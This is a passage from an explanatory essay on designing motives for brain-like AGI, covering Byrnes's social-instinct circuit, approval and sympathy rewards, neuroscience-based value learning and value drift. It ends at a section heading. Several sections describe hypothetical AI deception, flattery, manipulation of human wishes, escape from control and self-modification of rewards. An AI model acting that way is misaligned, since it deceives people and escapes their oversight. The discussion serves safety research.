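The next step is the most original and the least certain. Byrnes suggests that the flag cuts off the girl's attention to her own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The part of her cortex that represents feelings can then settle on whatever fits her other thoughts. Those thoughts are about her father, so it settles on pain. One of her predictors learned from her own scraped knees to associate this pattern with displeasure, so it responds. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as somebody else's.

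This works only if the predictor stops learning at such moments. Otherwise, each time the girl watched someone get hurt, the pattern for pain would occur without any pain of her own, and the predictor would learn to respond less to other people's pain. Under the simple rule from earlier, which moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, a response of 1 would fall to 0.35 after ten such occasions and 0.12 after twenty.

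Two more signals turn the father's pain into a reward or a punishment for the girl. One marks him as a friend or an enemy, and the other is her own brief jolt of arousal, which reflects how much is at stake for her in dealing with him. A simplified version of the calculation is:

reward = flag × friend or enemy × arousal × the other person's feeling

The flag is 1 or 0, "friend or enemy" is +1 or −1, and the feeling runs from −1 (agony) to +1 (delight). With invented numbers, if the girl's father is in pain at −0.8 and her arousal is 1, she gets −0.8, which gives her a reason to fetch some ice. If a stranger is in the same pain and her arousal is 0.2, she gets −0.16. If it is a bully she hates and her arousal is 1, the sign flips and she gets +0.8.

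Byrnes then argues that the same circuit produces the wish for approval. When the mother in the earlier example turns to look at her child's tower, the eye contact strongly activates the child's detectors while the mother is thinking about the child. Much of the child's reward from this circuit therefore comes when people feel good about the child in particular, and the child learns to want that.

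This could explain why some people crave admiration without being especially compassionate. Byrnes imagines a woman named Phoebe who barely reacts to people in the corner of her eye but reacts strongly when someone looks straight at her. Her circuit fires mainly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to seek approval more than to relieve suffering. He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. The theory also predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, will generally care more about status relative to compassion than other people do, but he hasn't checked this.

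### Findings and guesses

Byrnes considers the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the learned predictors well established. He feels "pretty good" about the parts that involve attention and reading others' feelings, and calls the finished circuit speculative and at best oversimplified.

| Part of the circuit | What researchers have observed | What Byrnes adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting others | Nearly all animals have innate behaviours towards their own species | One shared flag, perhaps in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus |
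| Reading their feelings | People can tell how others feel | A momentary cut in attention to one's own body, by an unknown chemical route |
| Friend or enemy | Rats free trapped rats, but only ones they are friendly with | Two opposed groups of hypothalamic cells, which nobody has found |
| Arousal | Activity in the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem nucleus, rises and falls within half a second | Arousal multiplies the reward |

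The rat experiments are the closest thing to a test of Byrnes's circuit, but he grants that the results can be explained without it. For example, rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats may simply find that squeak pleasant to hear. Psychologists at the University of Southern California found that people came to care more about someone whose joy they had learned to connect with their own reward. According to USC Dornsife, the university's college of letters and sciences, the effect was subtle but lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes thinks good experiences with a person can shift the friend-or-enemy signal, but ordinary conditioning would explain the USC finding without one.

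His theory is still changing. He used to think people want approval from those they admire, and now thinks they want it from anyone whose opinion feels important, such as a boss they only mildly like. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it. The third version of the circuit paper came out in May 2026 as the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Frequent revision is normal for a young theory, but it would be a problem for engineers who had already built an early version into a machine.

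The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the need for a special circuit. In a 2023 essay that Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, Millidge argues that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally apply those predictions to similar situations, including ones where someone else gets the reward or feels the pain. Byrnes replies that brains are very good at telling similar situations apart. Someone can love feta and dislike tofu though both are soft white blocks, and a brain could just as easily learn that a burn on someone else's hand causes it no pain.

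If Millidge is right, builders might get some empathy without having to build it in. High-functioning sociopaths are some evidence against his view, because they are capable learners without much empathy. But they don't show that the missing part is Byrnes's circuit.

### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

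| | They aren't thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good opinion of me feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | Provocation Reward: upsetting them feels good, so I pick fights |

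He would build the first row into an AGI and leave out the second. The simplest way is to fix the friend-or-enemy signal permanently at "friend". He thinks the machine would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough.

However, a machine that had never felt spite might be bad at recognising it in people, because the circuit detects other people's feelings with predictors that learned from one's own. Byrnes says builders might therefore have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find some artificial way to make up for its absence. In 2022 he also suggested that the human sense of fairness might grow out of the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case a machine without jealousy might not care about fairness.

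Byrnes's account of how people enforce norms suggests another drawback. A reader objected that a wish for approval explains why people follow norms, but not why anyone first began to punish people who broke them. Byrnes answered that punishment starts with ordinary anger. If one sister wants pizza and the other keeps pushing for sushi, the first begins to treat the second as an enemy. People then learn that anger at a behaviour is a sign of caring about it, so getting angry at liars becomes a way to impress someone who values honesty. On this account, people learned to police one another partly through the two rewards he wants to remove. A machine without them might be honest itself but tolerate dishonesty in others, unless it worked out why enforcement matters.

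One commenter on the 2026 notes thought the two rows might be impossible to separate anyway, because the processes that lead a mind to form friendships also tend to give it rivals. He expected separating them to get harder as the machine became more capable. Fixing a signal in the code prevents one source of hostility, but a machine could still learn to treat anyone who kept getting in its way as an obstacle.

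### Installing the rewards

Even if the theory is right, a programmer would have to find the machine's concepts of joy, pain and embarrassment among millions of unlabelled ones. The programmer could give the machine human-like emotions and copy the way the brain finds the matching concepts. Alternatively, the programmer could let the machine watch a lot of video until it has formed the concepts it needs to predict people, then search its network for those concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second option, but notes that both would benefit from a complete account of human emotions, which nobody has.

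The builders would then use face and voice detectors to make the machine attend to people, and would probably make doing so mildly rewarding. Watching video could trigger Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward needs live humans who can react to what the machine does. The builders could decide whose approval it sought by programming it to respond most strongly to certain people, which would give them more control than parents have over whose approval their teenagers seek.

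Live contact with people would be slow for a brain-like AGI. Byrnes has suggested that such a machine might think a thousand times faster than a person, though he stresses that the real figure could be far lower or higher. At that speed, a thousand hours of conversation would take six weeks around the clock, and the machine could have more than a century of experience in that time. A developer facing competition would be tempted to cut the conversation short, which would also reduce the machine's experience of approval.

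### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

Sympathy Reward gives a machine a reason to increase pleasure and reduce suffering. A powerful machine with no other social drive might put everyone on a heroin drip, like the robot in Byrnes's criticism of LeCun, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. It would be acting on real sympathy but have no reason to care whether people had agreed.

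Byrnes sees a weaker form of the same pull in people. Sympathy gives us some reason to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to step in when someone is struggling with a task that means a lot to them. He thinks sympathy was part of the motive for lobotomies. Most people would still refuse to drug a friend, which he attributes largely to Approval Reward.

The approval can be imaginary. Someone who pictures how her friend, or other people she respects, would react to the drugged drink immediately feels bad. Over the years, these imagined reactions become part of how she sees herself. She takes pride in being a person who respects others' wishes, and going against those wishes feels bad even when nobody could find out. Byrnes compares the result to virtue ethics, the view that morality is mainly about what kind of person to be. He thinks it is the only route to scrupulous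 honesty and sincere helpfulness.

He doesn't believe builders could skip all this and instead reward a machine for giving good advice. If the machine wanted people to be pleased with its answer now, it would produce a plan that sounded convincing, and experts already disagree about which safety plans are any good. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, it would have a reason to take control and make sure they were.

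*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history and helped to pass norms on. This outside support makes it plausible that approval teaches people to follow norms. It doesn't show whether the resulting pride would last in a machine much more powerful than everyone around it, and Byrnes finds the effects of approval harder to predict than those of sympathy.

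### Caring about the wrong things

The machine could draw its moral circle too narrowly or too widely. It might care no more about people than people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears.

In *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, Fiske (2009) draws on brain-imaging studies to argue that people must categorise someone as human, and so as having a mind, before they can empathise with them. Byrnes's flag would do something similar, and he lists several ways sympathy can fail. A person may not think about the sufferer at all, may fail to see them as a person, may regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may convince themselves that the sufferer is doing fine.

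Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to notice suffering. A person can relieve the discomfort by helping, but looking away is often easier. A machine with this drive that ran a hospital could reduce its discomfort by improving care or by no longer reading patients' complaints. Strengthening its sympathy would make both options more attractive. Byrnes thinks people look away less often than his theory might suggest partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, so here too approval has to make up for a weakness in sympathy.

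Builders would have some advantages over evolution. They could fix the friend-or-enemy signal and tune the machine's detectors to people. Byrnes would leave animals out of the detectors and rely on the machine to treat them well because most people want that, at least when it requires no sacrifice. But the detectors only begin the process that determines what the machine cares about. People who once saw bees as little robots may begin to care about them after reading an essay or because their friends do, and a machine's concern could shift in the same way.

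A commenter pointed out that compassion may also fade gradually instead of stopping at a clear boundary. A machine might care about everyone, but much less about people the further they are from its own country or views, and so become devoted to one nation's security. The arousal signal in Byrnes's circuit makes this quite likely, since it reduces sympathy for anyone who seems unimportant. Fixing the friend-or-enemy signal would not change that effect.

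### Good behaviour when nobody can catch you

Byrnes wavered for a long time over whether people's decency depends on some chance of being found out, and he presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts with people's desire to look good. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. Suppose a lie would gain someone 1 unit and exposure would lose them 100. Lying is a net loss on average if the chance of exposure is above 1%. A superintelligence might reduce that chance to one in a million, making the expected loss from exposure 0.0001. If it wanted admiration for its own sake, it could also brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

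The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon hero. Nobody can brainwash such a figure into approving of them, so this motive must work differently from ordinary status-seeking. The pessimist answers that such ideals need occasional contact with real people to last, and that people who are isolated or have unchecked power often go wrong. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and in Byrnes's opinion stayed fairly sane and humble. But Byrnes acknowledges that Lee's power was far from absolute, and one favourable case doesn't show how often powerful people stay decent.

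Byrnes then examines why he is honest. He would hate to get caught lying, even to someone who wouldn't much mind. But he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, even when he knows they will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he is right. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest and correct. A commenter suggested that this confidence might include an unspoken expectation that others will eventually agree with him, in which case the desire for approval would still be part of his motive.

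He concludes that some virtuous motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. Much of the evidence is one man's introspection, but it helps show which motive builders should test for, because fear of exposure and pride in honesty lead to the same behaviour until the machine finds a lie it can safely tell.

### Whether one motive wears down the other

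A machine with both sympathy and pride might follow every social norm while slowly changing those norms. If it wanted a world of maximum pleasure but took pride in respecting people's wishes, it could influence those wishes a little each year until people asked for such a world. It might do this without planning to. Byrnes's pessimist thinks the desire for an outcome will usually outweigh the pride in being virtuous, because the outcome is definite, while virtues are vague and depend on human opinions that the machine can influence.

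The optimist says a machine that took pride in respecting people would notice the pattern and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, the optimist argues, but a single powerful machine could look ahead. The pessimist objects that the optimist inconsistently wants virtues that don't aim at outcomes but still protect the long-term future. The optimist suggests that the machine might care about its life as a whole, both being considerate today and having steered people towards a good future. The pessimist points out that the two will sometimes conflict.

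Byrnes's best argument for the optimist is that Sympathy Reward should have some range of strengths at which sympathy matters without overriding everything else. If it were overwhelmingly strong, the machine would force bliss on everyone, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. The right settings should lie somewhere in between, though he admits that nobody knows where.

The right setting may also change as the machine gains power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forcing bliss on one person would earn the machine a sympathy reward of 1 but lose it 20 in pride. It would leave the person alone. But if it could force bliss on a thousand people at once, and the sympathy rewards added up while the lost pride stayed at 20, it would go ahead. Human sympathy mostly doesn't add up this way, and people often feel more for one trapped child than for thousands in a news report. In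 Byrnes's circuit, the reward depends on whoever one is thinking about at the moment, which should limit the total, though a machine might be able to think about a thousand people at once.

Byrnes now thinks builders might avoid this failure by getting the balance right, though he earlier suspected it was impossible to prevent. Keeping the balance as the machine learns raises what he calls the value drift dilemma, which he hasn't resolved.

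### Two routes to pride in honesty

Approval Reward can make someone proud of almost anything, so it matters which traits the machine comes to take pride in. Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. On the person-first route, Bob admires people who prize wine expertise, so he develops it to win their approval. On the desire-first route, Bob already loves wine, comes to admire people who talk about it with enthusiasm, and then feels proud to be like them.

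The person-first route has an obvious weakness as a way to make a machine honest. Suppose the builders make a machine want the approval of a man called Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh shows his approval whenever he feels it, but he may feel it when the machine hasn't been honest. The easiest thing for the machine to learn is how to come across well to him. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across affects what Hugh does next and so helps the machine predict him. Builders could try to freeze its motives while it was still winning approval by good means, but Byrnes doubts there would be such a moment.

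On the desire-first route, builders would give the machine a strong dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives wouldn't make it honest by themselves, since any capable agent, honest or not, will want to avoid confusion. Byrnes suggests that someone who loves understanding comes to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then takes pride in doing the same. He thinks this is how he and many other "nerds" became so scrupulous.

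Byrnes is unsure why people who love a subject tend to enjoy sharing it, almost as if everyone else loved it too. If this came from a false belief about other people, an intelligent machine would soon correct the belief and might lose the motive with it. Byrnes now suspects that it comes from interference between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which could survive a better understanding of other people. He calls this a fairly concrete question that he would like to settle.

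The desire-first route is also the one that would produce a machine like Byrnes, and he wonders how much of its appeal to him is familiarity. Many people love understanding but are not especially honest. Some scientists have faked data, and a good con artist may be fascinated by how people think. Byrnes would need to know what separates these people from scrupulous ones before he could write the difference into code. He also says that nobody starting from scratch would invent such a roundabout way to make a machine truthful. Pessimistically, he takes this as a sign that the plan will break under new conditions, and more optimistically, as a hint that there are better designs nobody has thought of.

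### The machine he would choose

Byrnes tentatively favours the motivation of what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to understand what people should do about the approach of superintelligence, tell them what it thought, and keep arguing when it believed they were wrong, but people would make the decisions. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan, but adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

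He prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. An assistant that wanted people's approval now would flatter them, and one that wanted their approval eventually might brainwash them. One that wanted to be helpful in the usual sense would be too polite to press an unwelcome point. A machine that acted by itself to prevent dangerous AI might succeed, but it would almost certainly escape human control, and any mistake in its values would then shape the whole future. Asking a machine for one limited invention would be safer, but he can't think of one that would stop someone else from building a dangerous AGI months later.

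An AGI with a disagreeable nerd's drives could fail too. It might be wrong, since disagreeable nerds often disagree with each other. Even if it was right, people might not believe it, particularly if the only effective response was drastic. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape and act on its own, and if it cared too little, it might work on a more entertaining puzzle instead. Byrnes thinks a level of concern between these extremes is possible because some people seem to have it, although those people have never been able to take over the world.

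One reader recommended a different motive, risk aversion, which William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed for AIs. A risk-averse AI would rather take a small, guaranteed payment than gamble on a takeover, so people could pay it for honest work. Byrnes answered with an example in which a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and honest advice will save everyone, but only if people believe it. If they would believe it less than half the time, the AI does better by rebelling, however cautious it is. An AI that cares a lot about guaranteed payment also has a reason to give pleasing but useless advice, which is sure to be paid for.

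The reader accepted that this was a flaw, but thought the chance of success could rise above 99% if people let the AI act without checking its plans. Byrnes replied that an AI nobody checks can already take whatever it wants. He puts so much weight on honesty as a motive in its own right because his scenario requires advice that people can't fully check, and a payment can only reward advice that looks good or has already worked.

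### Which brain research to do first

Byrnes thinks publishing the cortex's learning algorithms is harmful, because anyone could use them to build a capable machine whether or not they knew how to make it care about people. Studying the social drives helps, in his view, because people would learn sooner how to make such a machine safe. Most groups working towards brain-like AGI disagree with him about publishing. He names his own employer, Astera, along with Hawkins and LeCun, as committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly.

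The two kinds of research overlap. The predictors in his circuit belong to the learning subsystem, and a curiosity drive, though part of the steering subsystem, could make a machine more capable as well as better motivated. Still, a researcher can usually tell whether a project is mainly about how the cortex builds models or how the hypothalamus makes isolation unpleasant.

For the second kind, Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination as a candidate for the flag. Neuroscientists are already studying the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem one at a time. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would speed this up, and he thinks one is possible within years. It would also show the cortex, but he still supports making it, partly because it would bring emulation closer.

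Marblestone wants large brain-mapping projects too, and expects them to take more than a few years to produce results. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that maternal instinct makes him more hopeful about AI, since it lets a baby control a far more capable adult. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn that remark into a research programme. But he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence, and that if language models turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model won't help AI safety much.

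For his next project, which needs no new brain data, Byrnes wants to explain differences in human personality by the strength of innate drives. A programmer could then tell which drive settings lead to an adult who seeks the truth and which lead to one who tells people what they want to hear. One reader who had looked into the idea warned that Byrnes might find nothing, because research connecting personality to genes or brain circuits is sparse and scattered.

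## Learning values from brain data instead of copying the brain

Byrnes needs to understand the social drives well enough to write them in code. Other researchers would use neuroscience as evidence about what people want, or as training data for a machine that need not resemble a brain. They hope even a rough reading of the brain would help, since the machine could correct it later.

### Seven systems as a first guess

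In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into three parts: what all mammals want, what human intelligence adds, and what several thousand years of culture have added. They think a machine should start with the first part. They base their account of that part on the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems that mammals share.

| System | What it drives | Where it mainly lies |
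|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring, looking for food or shelter | Dopamine pathways, including the nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Attacking a particular threat | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey (part of the brainstem) |
| Fear | Freezing, then fleeing | Other parts of the same three regions |
| Lust | Courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
| Care | Looking after the young | Hypothalamus and the oxytocin system |
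| Panic and grief | Distress at separation | Periaqueductal grey, septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Friendly sparring and practice | Less clear, but includes the middle of the thalamus |

Scientists dispute this list. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for one, denies that each emotion has its own dedicated circuit.

Sarma and Hay propose that the machine treat the list as a starting estimate and improve it by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and works out what they want. They follow three principles from Stuart Russell: the machine's only purpose is to satisfy human values, it begins unsure what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices.

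Their example of a bad start is a household robot that knows the family dog is nutritious but not that the family loves it, and so cooks it. Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that the dog is a companion or that it is food. Suppose also that the family is three times as likely to play with a companion. Each game then triples the odds:

odds after *n* games = starting odds × 3ⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each game triples a robot's odds that the dog is a companion. A robot that starts at even odds needs five games to be 99% sure. One that starts at 9 to 1 in favor, because it knows that mammals form attachments, needs three, and one that starts at 1 to 99 needs nine. A robot that starts at zero will never learn that the dog is a companion, because tripling zero gives zero. A good first estimate therefore helps most when the robot has to act before it has seen much,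 and builders should avoid ruling anything out completely.

Sarma and Hay sometimes treat the seven systems as the machine's guess about people and sometimes as the core of its own goals. The difference matters a great deal for rage, because a robot that knows its owner has a rage system can anticipate an argument, but a robot with its own rage system may also get angry. Russell's first principle gives the machine no purpose of its own, so it fits only the use of the systems as a guess about people. Even then, the machine has to decide whether to help an angry owner take revenge.

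Their treatment of culture is weaker. They expect the machine to pick up cultural values by studying human books, films and news, but accept that some may lapse once circumstances change, as wartime habits do in peacetime. That seems harmless for cooking rituals, one of their examples, but the ban on slavery and the rule that doctors ask for consent are also products of culture, and few people would want a machine to treat those as temporary.

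Nobody has shown that a machine could learn human values this way. Sarma and Hay suggest partially testing the idea by running inverse reinforcement learning on videos of people and on videos of other mammals, then comparing the goals it infers. A large overlap would support their account of the first part of human values but provide little evidence about the third.

### A roadmap from neuroscientists

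*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) collects eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Marblestone is a co-author, so the paper's favorable treatment of Byrnes's approach is not independent support for it.

Two of the proposals are to simulate a whole brain, either from its wiring or from recordings of its activity and the body's behaviour. Another is to model the senses closely enough to reproduce their reliability. Others are to write programs that reason as people do, to train AI through stages modelled on evolution, and to use neuroscientists' methods to look inside artificial networks. The remaining two, which are the most relevant to values, are to work out what the brain rewards and to train AI models on recordings of brain activity.

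### Working out what the brain rewards

Mineault and colleagues suggest that if scientists knew the brain's reward functions, developers could screen them, build the useful ones into AI and leave out those behind aggression, power-seeking and flattery. In their roadmap, they consider several ways to find these functions.

One approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's internal activity best predicts recordings from a real brain. That network's objective is then a candidate for the brain's own. This has taught neuroscientists a lot about vision, but it is poor at telling objectives apart. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. The listeners were not translating German, so a good match is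 weak evidence of what a brain is trying to do. Scores on nine standard visual datasets also barely improved over six years.

Another way is for a scientist to read the prediction error *d* from dopamine cells and rearrange the earlier formula to find the reward:

r = d − gV(next) + V(now)

With the same numbers as before (d = 1.7, g = 0.9, V(next) = 3, V(now) = 2), the calculation gives the correct reward, 1. But the scientist has to estimate the two values of V separately. If she overestimates V(next) by a third, putting it at 4 instead of 3, the calculated reward falls by 90%, to 0.1. Dopamine cells also carry a mixture of signals, which makes *d* itself uncertain.

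The values a researcher is trying to measure in the brain also change. Drinking satisfies thirst quickly, but eating never completely satisfies the appetite for food, perhaps because the body can store fat. What people find rewarding also depends on their age and who they are with. A machine that copied the values measured at one moment, such as those of a hungry 20-year-old, might keep them permanently.

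Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from their behaviour, without electrodes, but many different wants can explain the same behaviour. Someone who checks her phone 80 times a day may value it highly or may have a habit she wants to break. The method usually assumes that people choose roughly what serves their wants, which favours the first explanation. Mineault and colleagues say it has so far worked only in small, simple settings. They suggest combining it with brain recordings, which might distinguish the two explanations, but hardly anyone has tried this.

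They acknowledge that the social rewards, which matter most for safety, are among the least understood. Their best example of a brain computing a learned reward still comes from songbirds.

### Training networks on brain recordings

The other proposal skips the reward function and directly trains a network to resemble the brain's activity. Unlike behaviour, which shows only what someone decided, a brain recording may also show how they decided it. Mineault and colleagues hope this would help with things people find hard to explain or might hide, such as moral judgement, intent and malice.

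The strongest evidence comes from vision. Artificial networks are easy to fool by changing an image in ways a person would hardly notice. Joel Dapello and colleagues, whose experiment the roadmap draws on, trained a network to recognise objects while also making its activity resemble recordings from 188 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques looking at 2,880 images. The roadmap reports a 20.9% gain in accuracy over an ordinary network under one attack of this kind, and an 11.1% gain on photographs of a different kind.

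However, an ordinary network is a weak baseline, because engineers can already defend networks by training them on altered images. Mineault and colleagues compared this defence with matching brain activity in a small simulation, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. Under attack, an ordinary student network got 45% right. A student that also matched the robust network's internal activity got 62%, and one trained on altered images got 68%. Using both methods added at most one percentage point. In a second simulation, the benefit of matching disappeared when the recordings were noisy, as brain recordings are.

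Later work supports the effect but makes it harder to explain. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that earlier researchers had matched to seven regions of the human visual system. Those matched to later regions resisted attack better. Networks matched to brain responses to the wrong images did not benefit, which suggests that the information in the recordings mattered. Networks that relied more on the medium-sized detail people use to recognise objects were also more robust (rank correlation 0.98). But training networks directly to rely on that detail did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it.

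A trait can correlate almost perfectly with good behaviour without causing it, so installing only the trait that seems to make people decent might not produce good behaviour.

Robustness also does not show that a network has become brain-like. The roadmap cites work in which robust networks matched brains better than ordinary ones did, but *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found the opposite for nine networks trained on altered images. These networks resembled one another but matched macaque visual cortex poorly.

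Language is closer to values than vision is. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three kinds of speech model to predict brain scans of eight people, recorded while each listened to 27 stories lasting 6.4 hours in all. The models became better at predicting scans for the one story held back for testing and at tasks that depend on meaning, and did better than models trained on scrambled scans. The largest gains came on two tasks where training on the internal activity of text models also helped, so a builder might get some of the same benefit without brain scans.

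A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), pooled several people's scans and again reported better performance on tasks involving meaning. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on fMRI scans also helps language models predict electrical recordings from the surface of the brain. This makes it less likely that the models are learning only the scanner's quirks.

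The experiment that bears most directly on values failed. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of people judging how wrong various deliberate and accidental acts were. Over 450 training runs, small language models were trained on the scans, on written moral questions, or on both. The models' ability to predict brain activity hardly changed. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.271 with the scans before training and 0.273 after training on both, and two other models got slightly worse. Adding the scans didn't consistently improve answers to the moral questions either.

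Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, and the largest model had only 864 million parameters (adjustable connections), which is tiny by current standards. A larger study might succeed, but it would have to do better than asking people, which is easy. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while the best brain-scan decoder in the roadmap's survey managed about 7 and the best implanted electrodes about 13. Brain data are therefore most likely to be worth collecting for things people can't or won't say.

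### Settling for bounded alignment

Minai's *Position Paper* sets a lower target. He thinks perfect alignment is impossible even in principle, because the creativity and independence that make an AGI useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. He proposes "bounded alignment", roughly the standard people expect of a well-behaved adult or a trained dog, in which an AGI's behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects.

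To get there, Minai would make the machine more like an animal in its drives and in how it processes information, so that people and machines could understand each other. He would also teach it values in stages from the start, as children learn not to throw tantrums long before they learn about justice. Developers currently train a model on vast amounts of data and correct its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

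He finds the roadmap's methods compelling in theory but "rather ambitious" for present science. That is fair for simulations of a whole human or rodent, but less fair for training on brain recordings, which several groups have already done on a modest scale. His own plan needs less data mainly because it is less specific. He offers no experiment showing that early moral training would last better, and he concedes that it could fail under stress, as it does in people.

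He also expects any general intelligence to have drives rooted in self-preservation. Sarma and Hay adopt Russell's first principle, which rules out an innate desire for self-preservation. The two papers therefore differ on one of the drives that matters most for safety, although both use animals as a guide.

The standard of a well-behaved adult may also be too low for a machine that people can copy. Suppose an agent takes a thousand actions a day and does something unacceptable once in a million actions. One agent would misbehave about once in three years, which is better than most people. A million copies would misbehave a thousand times a day in total. Imperfect people are easier to live with partly because they fail in different ways, whereas copies that share a flaw might all misbehave on the same day.

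The phrase "almost all humans" is also a problem, because a machine that treated 99.9% of the world's population well could meet the definition while persecuting the other eight million people.

### What people want and what they stand by

All these proposals use people or animals as a guide to good motives, but even a perfect measurement of human wants would include cruelty and favouritism. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing to war and to people's preference for their own family, party or race. They propose to copy selectively, guided by "well-defined safety objectives". Somebody has to define those objectives first, and they can't be obtained from the brain recordings. Byrnes also has to choose which motives to copy, and he leaves out the drives behind spite.

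Whether a machine should share a human want depends on the machine's job as well as on whether the want is good. Suppose scientists find that a typical mother cares as much about her own child's pain as about the pain of 50 strangers' children. A robot nanny might reasonably share that preference, but a machine that allocates hospital beds should not.

One reply is that people's brains also contain opinions about their own wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want. The woman with the phone habit might say, or a brain scan might show, that she would rather be free of it. A machine could learn to serve the wants that people endorse, which would deal with many bad habits and is a better target than behaviour alone. But people have also sincerely endorsed slavery and persecution, so measuring what people endorse doesn't establish whether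 it is right.

Sarma and Hay are more hopeful that conflicts between people will turn out to be shallow. In their example, one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian for the noodles, so both are happy with Thai. A very intelligent machine might find many such solutions that people have missed. It couldn't find one for someone who really wants to see a rival humiliated, because he wants the rival to lose.

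The machine would also need a rule for combining everyone's values. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that designers who leave ethics to society's views must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The answer could change if designers include children, future people or animals, or if they count strong feelings more than weak ones. Sarma and Hay mention his argument but think the field is too young to choose between learned values and a fixed ethical code. Minai thinks no single set of human values exists for a machine to align with.

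Brain data could still help builders choose which motives to keep. The data might show that two motives share a mechanism, so that removing one would damage the other, or that a motive people describe as noble is mostly a wish for status. Builders who work from data can also record which motives they kept or rejected, so that other people can object before the machine is switched on.

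## What happens when a brain-like agent edits its own motives

After builders have decided which motives to copy, a machine that can write to its own files can reopen the decision.

Imagine a brain-like AGI that runs a company's warehouses. It has a task drive, which rewards it for sending parcels out on time. It also has a sympathy drive, which rewards it when the people who work there are doing well and punishes it when they are miserable:

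reward = task + 0.5 × human welfare

In a made-up example, an agent scores 10 for task and 8 for welfare in an ordinary week. Welfare counts half, so its reward is 10 + 4 = 14. Its motives could change because it keeps learning, rewrites its reward function or builds a successor, or because its owners make many copies and keep the ones that perform best.

### Learning on the job

The agent plans mostly with its critic's predictions of reward. In its first months it watches the warehouse floor through cameras. When it slows the conveyor belts on a hot day, it sees relief on people's faces and its sympathy drive produces reward. The critic learns to predict 4 units of reward a week from looking after the staff.

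Then the company expands, and the agent manages most sites from tables of output and sick days. Its sympathy drive responds to faces and voices, but the agent now encounters these in only one week out of four. The drive gives a reward of 4 in that week and nothing in the other three, so the critic's estimate falls towards the average of 1. The weight on welfare in the code is still 0.5, but the agent plans as if it were 0.125.

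Continual learning tends to preserve the desires that regularly lead to reward and to weaken those that lead to it rarely, or only in places where the agent no longer looks. For example, an agent that counts parcels every hour doesn't lose its desire to send them out.

This kind of loss is reversible as long as the drive itself is intact. If the owners sent the agent back to the cameras, the critic's estimate would climb towards 4 again. But the agent might not choose to go back on its own, because looking at the floor will be unpleasant if conditions there have got worse in the meantime.

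### Deleting sympathy

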